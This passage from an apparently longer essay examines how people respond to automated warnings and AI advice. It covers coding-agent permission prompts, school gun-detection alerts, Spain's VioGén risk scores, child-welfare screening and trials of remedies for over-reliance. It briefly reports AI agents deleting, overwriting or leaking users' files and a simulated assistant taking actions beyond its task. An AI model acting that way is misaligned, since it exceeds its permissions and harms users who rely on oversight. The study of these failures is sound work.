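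The last answer would matter a great deal if true, because those are the requests that can do lasting damage. But it is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% of testers who caught a clearly dangerous command. The setting may explain some of the difference, since 30.8% of respondents said they are more careful at work than on personal projects, and a tester's practice code is neither. Much of it may come from asking people to describe themselves. Such answers can be unreliable, as they were from the pilots who "remembered" signs of an engine fire that never appeared.

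People may also read a prompt carefully and learn very little. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of problems with agents' file access, including cases where agents overwrote, deleted or leaked files. They judged that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do (a few reports involved both). Public complaints can't show how often agents cause damage, since people rarely post about a session that went well.

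A prompt to run a setup script, for example, shows the script's name. To find out what it does, the user has to open and read the script, which may take ten minutes instead of ten seconds. Few people will do that dozens of times a day, so a user may read every prompt without ever verifying anything.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) avoided this difficulty by describing each action in plain language. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Seven of the actions, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the assistant had been asked to do. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant. Each member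 of the third group first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing whether the assistant could take them without asking, had to ask first or could never take them.

| How participants gave permission | Prompts per person | Out-of-task prompts approved | Out-of-task actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| AI model reviewed first | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
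| Set their own rules first | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

Although they were amateurs, the people who decided every action blocked far more than the testers did. They had only 18 prompts, too few to form much of a habit, and could understand each one. The two figures measure different things, however. Nearly everyone in the first group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would be happy for an assistant to make unasked, whereas the testers faced a command that no sensible person would want.

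The two groups with fewer prompts weren't more careful, which suggests that the number of prompts wasn't all that mattered. People who had set rules approved about two-thirds of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. This doesn't seem to be just because they had already used "never" for the actions they minded, since rules blocked only 31 of the 245 out-of-task actions in this group. The overall share that went ahead was still much higher than among people who decided everything.

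The participants who set rules in Yan's study chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision. Setting rules doesn't seem to have made them feel more in control, since all three groups rated their control highly and the ratings didn't differ reliably. They may have taken a prompt as a sign that the assistant was respecting their wishes, but the study didn't test this. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the group that set rules, which makes the comparison less reliable, although the gap of about 20 percentage points is large. Reducing the number of prompts is evidently not enough to make people reject more of the actions they never asked for.

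### Authority or repetition

A doctor who overrides 98.9% of alerts and a programmer who approves 97% of an agent's requests are both choosing the response that lets them continue working, even though the doctor seems to give the system too little authority and the programmer too much.

| | Drug alerts | Permission prompts |
|---|---|---|
| What the message conveys | Something may be wrong with the order | The agent wants to act |
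| Response that lets the work continue | Override | Approve |
| How often people give that response | 46.2–96.2% across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed | 97% in Claude Code |
| What a high rate resembles | Distrust | Deference |

A single habit of clicking through interruptions could explain both rows of figures. Authority could also explain them, but only if doctors have a low opinion of their software and programmers have a high opinion of theirs. A high approval rate is poor evidence of deference, because people also click through warnings from a system they openly disregard.

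The behavior of Claude Code's users is a more direct reason to doubt that authority explains most of the approvals. They reject 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its permission prompts, even though both come from the same agent and the same company. Users who approved commands simply because they regarded the agent as the expert would probably approve its plans as readily.

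Plans differ from prompts in ways that could matter. They come up less often, and a user can judge a plan against what she wanted without understanding every command. Plans may also deserve rejection more often, since a safe plan can still differ from what she had in mind. Authority may also depend on the subject, as when she thinks the agent knows far more than she does about shell commands but nothing special about her goals. The contrast therefore counts against a general deference to AI, but users may still defer on technical details.

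Repetition within a session can't be the whole explanation either. Even early on, about 83% of the testers who faced a dangerous command approved it. They may have brought the habit of approving commands from their own work, cared little about practice code or failed to recognise the danger. They may also have assumed that a well-known agent wouldn't propose something destructive, which would be an effect of authority, but nobody asked them about this.

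The survey by Salerno and colleagues gives some support to both causes, repetition and authority. In it, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and one interviewee said that seeing similar requests had made them stop caring. A larger share, 57.0%, said they grant permission more readily when they trust the tool or its vendor. These figures don't show that authority is the stronger influence, because the question about trust covered both reputation and the respondent's own experience with the tool, which comes from repetition. People who grant permission more readily may also still look at requests just as closely.

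Repeated harmless requests can give an agent authority. Someone who starts with no idea how often an agent proposes something dangerous, and then sees 50 harmless requests, could reasonably put the chance that the next one is dangerous at about 2%. She pays less attention because she has learned that the agent is usually safe. In a log, her clicks look the same as those of someone who has stopped reading. If the agent then proposes something destructive, the user who has learned to trust it should become more careful once she sees the proposal, while the one who has stopped reading won't notice it.

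The hospital records also provide evidence about authority that comes from an employer. A hospital chooses its prescribing system and can require a reason for each override, recorded under the doctor's name. In Alabama, people overrode nearly every allergy alert despite this pressure. Recording overrides seems to deter nobody when everyone's record looks the same and no penalty follows. It could affect a lone warehouse supervisor very differently if her manager asks about each warning she dismisses.

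We can't separate the effects of authority and repetition in these records, because nobody varied the two independently. A company could do so by sending identical permission prompts under the name of either a famous agent or an unknown one, and planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous command either early or late in the session. Comparing users' responses between the two names would show the effect of reputation, while comparing early and late responses would show the effect of repetition. If the company also recorded who opened the script before deciding, it would learn which factor makes people stop checking and which only makes them more willing to agree with what they have read.

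## Cases from schools, police and child protection

When a warning goes badly wrong in a public agency, inspectors, journalists and lawyers sometimes work out what people looked at before they responded. They may also trace how the warning passed from person to person, which matters less when a doctor or programmer is alone at a screen.

### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County, Maryland, uses Omnilert, software that searches footage from school cameras for guns. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the central safety office review each alert. If they validate it, they notify the police, and if they cancel it, nothing more should happen. Other administrators receive the alerts and cancellations only for their information.

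On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student with a bag of Doritos was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. The school system gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's resource officer, who calls the local precinct |
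| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The reviewers had therefore reached the right answer 17 minutes before the police arrived. Officers still detained the students at gunpoint. TMZ's *Teens Sue High School After A.I. Surveillance Mistakes Doritos Bag for Gun* (2026) describes body-camera video, obtained by NBC News, that shows officers searching one student before finding the bag in the trash.

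Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. She told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the grounds. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the cancellation message. The office also couldn't verify the district's claim that it had trained administrators in person, because the office received no attendance logs.

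The students sued on 17 November 2026, and their allegations remain unproven. According to International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the complaint says the alert carried a 90% confidence rating and the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot more than ten minutes after the cancellation. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation. The suit also alleges that the responding officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns.

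The inspector general's account supports the view that the principal didn't know about the cancellation when she called, but it relies on what she said afterwards. If she didn't know, she can't have discounted the judgment of the three people whose job was to assess the alert, and the fault is mainly in how the cancellation was communicated to her. If she did know, she trusted the alert, or her own reading of the image, over their judgment.

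In both versions she examined the image before reporting it, so a log of her clicks would record a check. In The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, an Omnilert spokesman says the image still looks like a gun to most people, while the student, who saw it that night, says it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert's monitoring team had "verified" the image before forwarding it. Someone who knew this could reasonably have given the alert more weight, although the company says it forwards anything that could be a firearm.

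Reporting a doubtful image can be sensible, because ignoring a real gun could be disastrous. But the principal could have reported it to the central safety office, which would have told her about the cancellation. Even the district wasn't clear that she should have done so. Its spokesperson first said she had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, then clarified that administrators are expected to work with the central office.

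The warning also became more definite as people passed it on. Omnilert had flagged a possible gun for review, but the police were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. That report came through a principal and a fellow officer, so the police had more reason to believe it than an alert from the software alone. A warning can gain authority this way even if nobody thinks highly of the system that produced it.

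The officers may not have thought much of the AI system. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that, according to the complaint, one officer told the students afterwards that "AI is not the best" and another swore about "Omnilerts". They had just seen the system fail, but the plural suggests that they had dealt with its alerts before. In Kelleher's *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, another of the students' lawyers argues that people let AI "substitute for their judgment". That may be true of some of them, but the alert's cancellation not getting through explains most of what happened, even if nobody had much faith in AI.

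If the allegation is true, the officers' failure to look at the picture is harder to excuse. They had little time. According to the complaint, they were dispatched at 7:21, two minutes before the first officer arrived. But their department already knew the alert had been cancelled. Ten of its 15 recipients worked for the police, and one of the three people who had cancelled it was a police sergeant.

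Searching the student was also a check, and it gave the right answer. But the students bore most of the harm from the search, and an official can easily give too little weight to harm that falls on someone else.

### How often does a cancellation fail?

The district had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. A 90% confidence rating is therefore a poor guide to whether an alert needs a police response, as expected when real guns are so rare. News reports about the lawsuit describe the other 99% as false positives, which may be slightly too high because an alert about an officer's own gun, for example, could be correct and need no response.

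The quick cancellation at Kenwood is weak evidence of a careful review because, as with the drug alerts in Seoul, someone who dismissed every alert without looking would nearly always be right. The complaint's statement that the reviewers recognised the bag of chips is better evidence.

At Kenwood, a correct check failed to stop a police response, but one case can't show how often this happens. The students' lawyer says the county has 12 false alerts a day. If each alert went to a dozen people besides the reviewers, and each of them had a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the cancellation and calling the police, police would be called about a cancelled alert roughly once a week. People would almost certainly have noticed armed police responding to cancelled alerts every week, so the real chance is probably much lower. Even so, the calculation supports the inspector general's recommendation that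 the district review how many people receive alerts.

Omnilert responded to the lawsuit by saying that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". This would be dangerous as an absolute rule, because reviewers will sometimes cancel an alert about a real gun, and a principal may see something the camera can't. A safer rule would let a principal reopen the alert, but only by contacting the people who canceled it or by reporting new evidence. The district told TMZ that it still uses Omnilert in all its schools.

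### A clarinet that passed review

In December 2025, a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after a different system, ZeroEyes, mistook a student's clarinet for a gun. Jacobs explains in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that analysts at ZeroEyes confirm each detection before the company notifies the school or the police. Everyone followed that procedure in Florida, but the analysts were wrong, whereas at Kenwood the police came even though the district's reviewers were right.

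The mistake may have been understandable. The principal asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, which suggests that the student may have been holding the clarinet like one.

The analysts also had little independent evidence. In Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, a ZeroEyes spokesperson says that analysts' screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun, and that they don't see a live feed. They therefore judge an image the software has already flagged as a possible gun, without having seen the student walk down the corridor with an instrument. Undark reports that systems of this kind reportedly take less than five seconds from capturing the image to sending officers. An analyst with so little time can reject an obvious umbrella, but may have to guess at anything less clear.

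The Florida district pays $250,000 for ZeroEyes but gave reporters no figures on how many alerts had been correct. Outsiders hear about a false detection only if the analysts let it through, so without those figures they can't tell whether the analysts stop nearly all false detections or very few.

Human reviewers also can't catch a gun that the software never detects. Omnilert was running at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 when a student shot and killed another student, but his gun was not visible to the cameras running the software, so the reviewers had no alert to examine.

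### Scanners at the school door

Baltimore City, a separate district from Baltimore County, uses Evolv scanners at the entrances to its high schools. WCBM, a local radio station, reports that the scanners in a pilot programme processed about 14,000 entries each morning and gave alerts for about 30% of them. Most of the alerts were for harmless items such as laptops, water bottles and glasses cases. The scanners detected no guns in the previous school year and, by the time of WCBM's report, had detected one BB gun in the current one.

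Those figures imply about 4,200 alerts each morning, an average of roughly 79 for each of the district's 53 scanners. If staff took half a minute to look through each bag, they would need about 40 minutes per scanner, and they would probably search the last bag less carefully than the first. An analyst quoted by the Dallas Observer worries about this, and alert fatigue in hospitals suggests that he is right to. The published figures don't measure how thoroughly staff searched.

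An earlier pilot at six schools found 10 weapons from more than 17,500 alerts, according to Baltimore Fishbowl's *Baltimore City considers new weapons detection system for all public high schools*. That is about 0.06% of alerts, or one in 1,750, though a district spokesman put it at 1%. Searching a bag is still worthwhile if missing a weapon is at least 1,750 times as bad as the delay and intrusion of a search, and many parents would say that it is. WMAR-2 News reports that staff reduced false alerts by having students take their laptops out of their bags before walking through the detector.

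These scanners give far more false alerts than Omnilert, but each false alert probably does much less harm. Usually a staff member at the door looks in the student's bag, and the student is there to explain. A school can therefore tolerate many false alerts if someone makes an easy check before calling the police, but even rare ones are dangerous if the police are the first to check effectively.

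### Risk scores for domestic violence

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a woman is to suffer further violence from a partner or former partner. An officer answers 35 questions, largely from an interview with the woman, and the software assigns her case a risk level. Until recently, the levels were negligible, low, medium, high and extreme. A woman at extreme risk gets 24-hour protection, while one at low risk gets little more than follow-up calls.

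Police officers accept the software's risk level about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), which reprints a New York Times investigation. But BBC News' *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* traces the figure to a 2014 study, so it may not describe what officers do today. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) and The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) both say that officers can raise the level by hand, but neither mentions whether they can lower it. If they can't, the 95% would also include cases where officers thought the level was too high.

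The 95% figure can't show how many officers accepted a level without thinking about it. Officers answer the questions themselves, so the score already reflects much of their own judgment. An officer who finds a case alarming may answer the doubtful questions in ways that raise the score, and then have no reason to change the result.

By 2024, the Spanish government had counted at least 247 women killed by a current or former partner after an assessment by the VioGén software. In judicial reports published between 2010 and 2022, The New York Times found the risk levels of 98 women who were killed. The software had placed 55 of them at the lowest levels, negligible or low.

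About 83% of active VioGén cases in 2024 were rated below medium risk. If the share was similar in earlier years, the remaining 17% accounted for 44% of the deaths, and a woman rated at medium risk or above was nearly four times as likely to be killed as a woman rated lower, despite having more protection. The ratings therefore seem to help identify women in greater danger, and officers who ignored them would probably do worse. The ministry objects to judging VioGén by these deaths because some happened more than a year after the first assessment and others involved a different partner.

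Homicide is also too rare for anyone to predict well. The 247 deaths are about 0.03% of the 814,000 women reported as victims since 2007. Repeat violence is a fairer test. About 8% of women at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk reported further harm, and others were probably harmed again but didn't report it. An officer who takes "negligible" literally will badly underestimate the risk.

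### When the second check uses the same score

In 2016, Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville after her husband had punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day she asked a judge for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing the VioGén rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a verdict against the state for failing to measure the risk adequately and protect her.

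The judge was supposed to be a second check on the police assessment, but a judge who relies on the score will tend to repeat its mistakes. The judge in this case could have given more weight to Escarraman's swollen black eye, which he didn't need the software to interpret.

Not all judges treat the score this way. A judge in Malaga told BBC News that VioGén is only one of the things she considers, and that she sometimes grants orders to women rated at negligible or low risk. Another judge in the same city refused an order to Lina, a woman rated at medium risk, who died in a fire at her home about three weeks later. Her former partner is accused of starting the fire. It isn't known whether the score influenced the refusal.

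In January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack. A police report noted that she was tired during questioning and wanted to go home. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. Her neighbours, who had heard her screams, said that the police never interviewed them.

A more sceptical officer might have learned nothing new from rereading Hemid's answers. If a woman leaves things out because she is tired or afraid, both the officer's judgment and the software's score become less reliable. One woman said she was repeatedly rated low risk because she was too ashamed and afraid to tell the police everything. A lawyer later helped her get a rating of extreme risk. A useful check in such cases requires information from a neighbour, a teacher or a second interview, but some officers are responsible for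 more than 100 women.

Raising the risk level also commits the police to more patrols and surveillance. A commander in Seville said that about 20 new cases arrive there each day and that protecting every victim would be impossible. An officer might therefore accept a low level because her unit has nobody to spare, and the records would make it look as if she trusted the software.

### What Spain has changed

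An updated system, VioGén-2, has been running since October 2024, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, 2025). *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The Star, 2025) reports that the new software can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, and that police must enter more information about each victim. Some women will also get personalised protection plans.

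The rules for using it are in the Spanish Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), which took effect at the end of June 2025. They require the police to alert judges and prosecutors to cases that could become more violent, and they classify the compulsory protective measures for each level.

Removing the lowest level takes away a misleading label, and extra questions could improve the score, but officers may still accept the software's result as readily as before. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told BBC News that there are no good answers about how police and others use the tool in their decisions. The ministry has rarely given academics access to the data, and nobody has independently audited the algorithm from the inside.

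### Child-welfare screeners who saw wrong scores

Better evidence about how officials treat a wrong score comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone phones its child-welfare hotline, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator to the family. Since August 2016, software has given most cases a score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records. If the software predicts a high enough risk that a child will have to leave home, the screen shows "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

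For a time, a fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so the software showed some scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had done in 11,802 cases. The accident is unusually informative because it would have been unethical to show workers wrong scores deliberately.

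Workers sent an investigator in 66% of the cases marked as mandatory. When the mark was a mistake, they sent one in 57% of cases and closed the other 43%, even though closing each case required a supervisor's approval. They were better at noticing danger that the score had missed. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others.

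The investigations suggest that the workers were right. The county later offered services to the family in more than half of the underestimated cases that the workers investigated in this range, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

The workers took some account of the software. Before its introduction, they investigated 58% of the cases that it would have marked as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But they may not have noticed that particular scores were wrong. If the faulty query had counted a family's several earlier investigations as zero, a worker who opened the records would still have seen them, and could have sent an investigator because of that history without giving the score much thought.

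The two groups of officials had different evidence and different powers:

| | VioGén | Allegheny County |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the score | Officers' answers to 35 questions | Administrative records |
| Other evidence | The interview, and any witnesses or documents the officer has time for | The phone call and the original records |
| How staff can depart from it | By raising the level | By investigating or closing a case, with approval needed to close a marked one |
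| How often they did | About 5% of all assessments | 34% of marked cases, and 43% of wrongly marked ones |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the Spanish figure covers every assessment, right or wrong, and the American ones cover only cases that the software marked as mandatory. The two groups also had different evidence, which probably matters more. Allegheny's workers could hear the caller and read the correct records, neither of which depended on the faulty calculation. A Spanish officer who has only the interview has already used most of it to produce the score, so has little else to check the score against.

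De-Arteaga and colleagues found little sign that workers corrected scores that were too high, except among the highest scores. Workers may have thought an unnecessary investigation was better than leaving a child in danger. That choice is defensible, though the family bears much of the harm, as the students at Kenwood did.

Whether the fault changed a score also depended on what was in the family's records, so the cases with wrong scores may have differed in other ways that workers could see. Most displayed scores were correct or close to it, and workers might react differently to a system that was often badly wrong.

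De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers' previous experience may have helped, because the county had trained them to read the records before the score existed. It is unclear whether workers hired later, who have always had the score, would read the records as closely.

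## Trials of ways to get people to check

Allegheny County's workers had learned to read the records before the software arrived. An employer whose staff have always used a system can't give them that experience. Researchers have tried remedies that are easier to apply. These change what people believe about a system, when they see its advice, what a warning contains, or who is held responsible for the result.

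A trial of any remedy should count how often people reject correct advice as well as how often they follow wrong advice. A supervisor who ignored every ammonia warning would never evacuate over a false alarm, but she would be no safer, because she would also ignore warnings of real leaks.

### Telling people that the system makes mistakes

The easiest remedy to add is a sentence or two on the screen warning that the AI can be wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 616 people. Participants played doctors classifying tissue samples as diseased or healthy by whether dark or light cells were in the majority. They could see the cells themselves. An AI recommendation appeared above each of 60 samples, and it was wrong for all ten samples with one particular 60/40 mix of colours. Participants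 then classified 25 more samples with the AI switched off.

In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure. In the other two experiments, some participants read a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The table gives error rates on the mix that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment and message | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was switched off |
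|---|---|---|
| 1: no figure | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute's first experiment mainly supports giving people a figure, whether it is the error rate or the accuracy rate. They conclude that it helps to stress the error rate instead of the accuracy rate, but the two groups that got a figure did not differ significantly.

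The message may simply have reminded people to look at the cells. It doesn't seem to have worked by correcting an inflated opinion of the AI. The true error rate was 17%, and people who got no figure estimated it at 22% on average. That was closer than the estimates from people told "20% wrong" (27%) or "80% correct" (35%), yet the people who got no figure followed the wrong recommendations most often. They gave their estimates after the task, so they may have thought better of the AI earlier.

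The general warning cut errors by almost half in the second experiment and by very little in the third, which repeated the second with an extra group. Across the two experiments combined, the error rate was about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. In the third experiment, people who had read the warning still made eight times as many errors as people who worked alone.

Vicente and Matute also report that the warning protected people once the AI was off. They base this on their third experiment, in which the unwarned group then differed significantly from people who had never had the AI, while the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the warning protected people.

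In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian students in their final school year eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT. Half of the answers were wrong. Before starting, 19 of the students read a text about how ChatGPT works, the mistakes it makes and how to use it sensibly. The other 17 read only a brief introduction.

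Students who had read the full text of the lesson accepted 49% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. They also rejected 37% of its right answers, compared with 19%, a statistically significant difference. Since half of the answers were right, students who had read the full text wrongly accepted or rejected ChatGPT's answer in about 43% of puzzles, compared with about 38% in the other group.

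The study had too few students (36) to support the claim in its title. Judging by the spread of the results, the lesson could have lowered acceptance of wrong answers by as much as 27 percentage points or raised it by 13, so it might have worked as well as the warning in Vicente and Matute's second experiment. There is firmer evidence that the lesson made students reject good answers.

The difference between the tasks may also explain why suspicion had less of a downside in one study than in the other. Anyone who doubted the AI's opinion of a tissue sample could count cells, but a student who doubted ChatGPT had to solve the puzzle. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so the extra time may have made them warier without making them better at telling the two apart.

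A warning that tells people when to doubt the system might avoid this drawback. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin (2021) in which over-reliance fell significantly after people read a short text cautioning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data. In the warehouse, "the detector can be wrong" gives the supervisor little to act on. If she knows that it often reacts to an ammonia-based floor cleaner, she can ask whether anyone has just cleaned the floor.

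Other kinds of teaching may work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI-literacy intervention improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. Lowering trust in AI is not enough by itself. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which discrediting AI as a source reduced people's general trust in it but not the influence of its misinformation on their reasoning.

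### Deciding before seeing the advice

Other remedies interrupt people as they decide, without trying to change their opinions. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

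Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the three forcing designs, people either decided before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their choice, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it. The three designs did about equally well, so the results can't show whether deciding first is better than waiting.

| | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs | No AI |
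|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it picked the wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Picked the right ingredient over all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Wrong suggestions had lowered people's accuracy, and forcing recovered a little under half of that loss. It barely changed accuracy over all meals, so people must have done worse on the meals where the AI was right. By subtraction, their accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%.

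Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people had reacted the same way to an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, forcing would have lowered their overall accuracy by about four percentage points. At that error rate, forcing would be worthwhile only if a workplace considered following a wrong suggestion several times worse than rejecting a right one.

Users minded the forcing designs less than the paper's abstract suggests. On a five-point scale, they rated these designs as more complex than immediate suggestions (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted them slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use them frequently (3.62 against 3.78), but both differences could be due to chance. According to the abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The main evidence for this is a correlation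 across participants: those who liked or trusted a system more did worse when it was wrong. This may be because trusting people follow more suggestions under any design.

Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy hard thinking. That was true of the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, those people's share of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11%, while the others' rise from 3% to 6% could be due to chance. But both groups became much better at spotting the right ingredient, which is closer to noticing that a warning is false.

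Later results are mixed. Kokje (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found that delaying the AI's advice and showing it only in some cases reduced over-reliance, but people also disregarded correct advice more often. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 participants, especially those who did not enjoy effortful thinking.

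It is also hard to get someone to form her own judgment before she sees a warning when the warning is what alerts her to the problem. The warehouse supervisor has no opinion about the compressor room until the message arrives. Her employer could instead require her to enter the current gauge reading before the message shows how confident the detector is. She would then have to read the gauge, and the system would record that she had done so.

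The delay would need care. Thirty seconds cost Buçinca's participants nothing except patience, but a leak can spread in that time.

### Explaining the advice

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which explanations of an AI's reasoning increased people's trust in both its right and wrong suggestions, although designers often hope that explanations will help people spot mistakes. Showing people sources worked better, because it made them more likely to accept right suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones.

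*AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the task unaided. This agrees with the checking rule, because a check that takes less effort is worthwhile more often. If the explanation is "Pressure has fallen by a third since midnight", the supervisor knows which gauge to read and what she should find there. A list of 14 factors that the detector weighed would give her more to read and nothing to compare it with.

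Holding back part of an explanation to make people think may be a mistake. In two experiments with 474 people, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* compared partial explanations with full ones and with none. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting short texts. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but full explanations reduced it more. A person given a full explanation of a route can follow each step and add up the distance.

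An explanation can also make a system seem more authoritative. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices using AI recommendations, with or without an explanation of the features behind each one. They looked for automation bias in the strict sense, where someone abandons a correct first judgment for a wrong recommendation.

Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer of these mistakes. But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger feeling that the AI was responsible for the decision, and both of those were associated with more mistakes. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects for right recommendations that could have corrected a person's error.

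This experiment randomized only the explanation. People who trusted the AI more may have differed in other ways, so trust and responsibility were correlated with mistakes but may not have caused them. The correlations fit what Skitka's students reported about off-loading responsibility.

### Graded alarms and fewer alerts

In the Berlin chemical plant simulation, giving people access to the evidence nearly eliminated their tendency to ignore alarms that were mostly false. A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, shows how likely the danger is. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, tested the two remedies together in two studies. Changing the proportions of the different alert types did not affect performance, and graded alarms showed no benefit over plain ones when checking took more effort.

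Grading may add so little once people can check because checking can be the right choice for every grade. Suppose the ammonia detector sorts its 1,098 warnings into 100 marked "probable", of which 80 are true, and 998 marked "possible", of which 19 are true. Under the checking rule, with the original costs, the supervisor should check every warning that has between a 0.1% and a 90% chance of being true. Both grades are in that range, so she should check all the warnings.

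If the loss from each check were five times as large, she should evacuate without checking when a warning is graded "probable" but still check when it is graded "possible". This would reduce her total losses by only about 5%, because she would still need to check 91% of the warnings. Grading should help more when nobody can check, or when warnings with the lowest grade are so unlikely to be true that people can safely ignore them.

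Hospitals also grade alerts, and some of them change what the doctor can do as well. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno and colleagues, 2009) compared two American academic hospitals that used the same service to detect dangerous drug combinations. Doctors complied with 29% of alerts at the hospital that ranked them by severity and 10% at the one that did not.

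For the most severe alerts, compliance was 100% at the first hospital and 34% at the second. But the first hospital's system blocked those orders, so doctors there had to comply whether or not they had looked at the patient's chart. The moderately severe alerts are better evidence because doctors could override them. Compliance with those was 29% at the first hospital and 10% at the second. The two hospitals may have differed in other ways, and compliance doesn't show whether doctors checked the alerts.

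In a randomised trial of nearly 2,000 clinicians, Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that made it very hard to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen its effect. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

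Removing alerts avoids that problem and saves time, but removing the wrong ones will cause omission errors. A high override rate is a poor guide to which alerts are useless, since Park and colleagues found that doctors in Seoul had overridden 15 of 28 relevant alerts. Alerts about drugs that the patient has already taken without harm are safer to remove. After removing alerts, a hospital should count patient harm as well as overrides, because removing only alerts that doctors always dismissed will lower the override rate even if nobody reads the remaining ones more carefully.

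### Making people answerable

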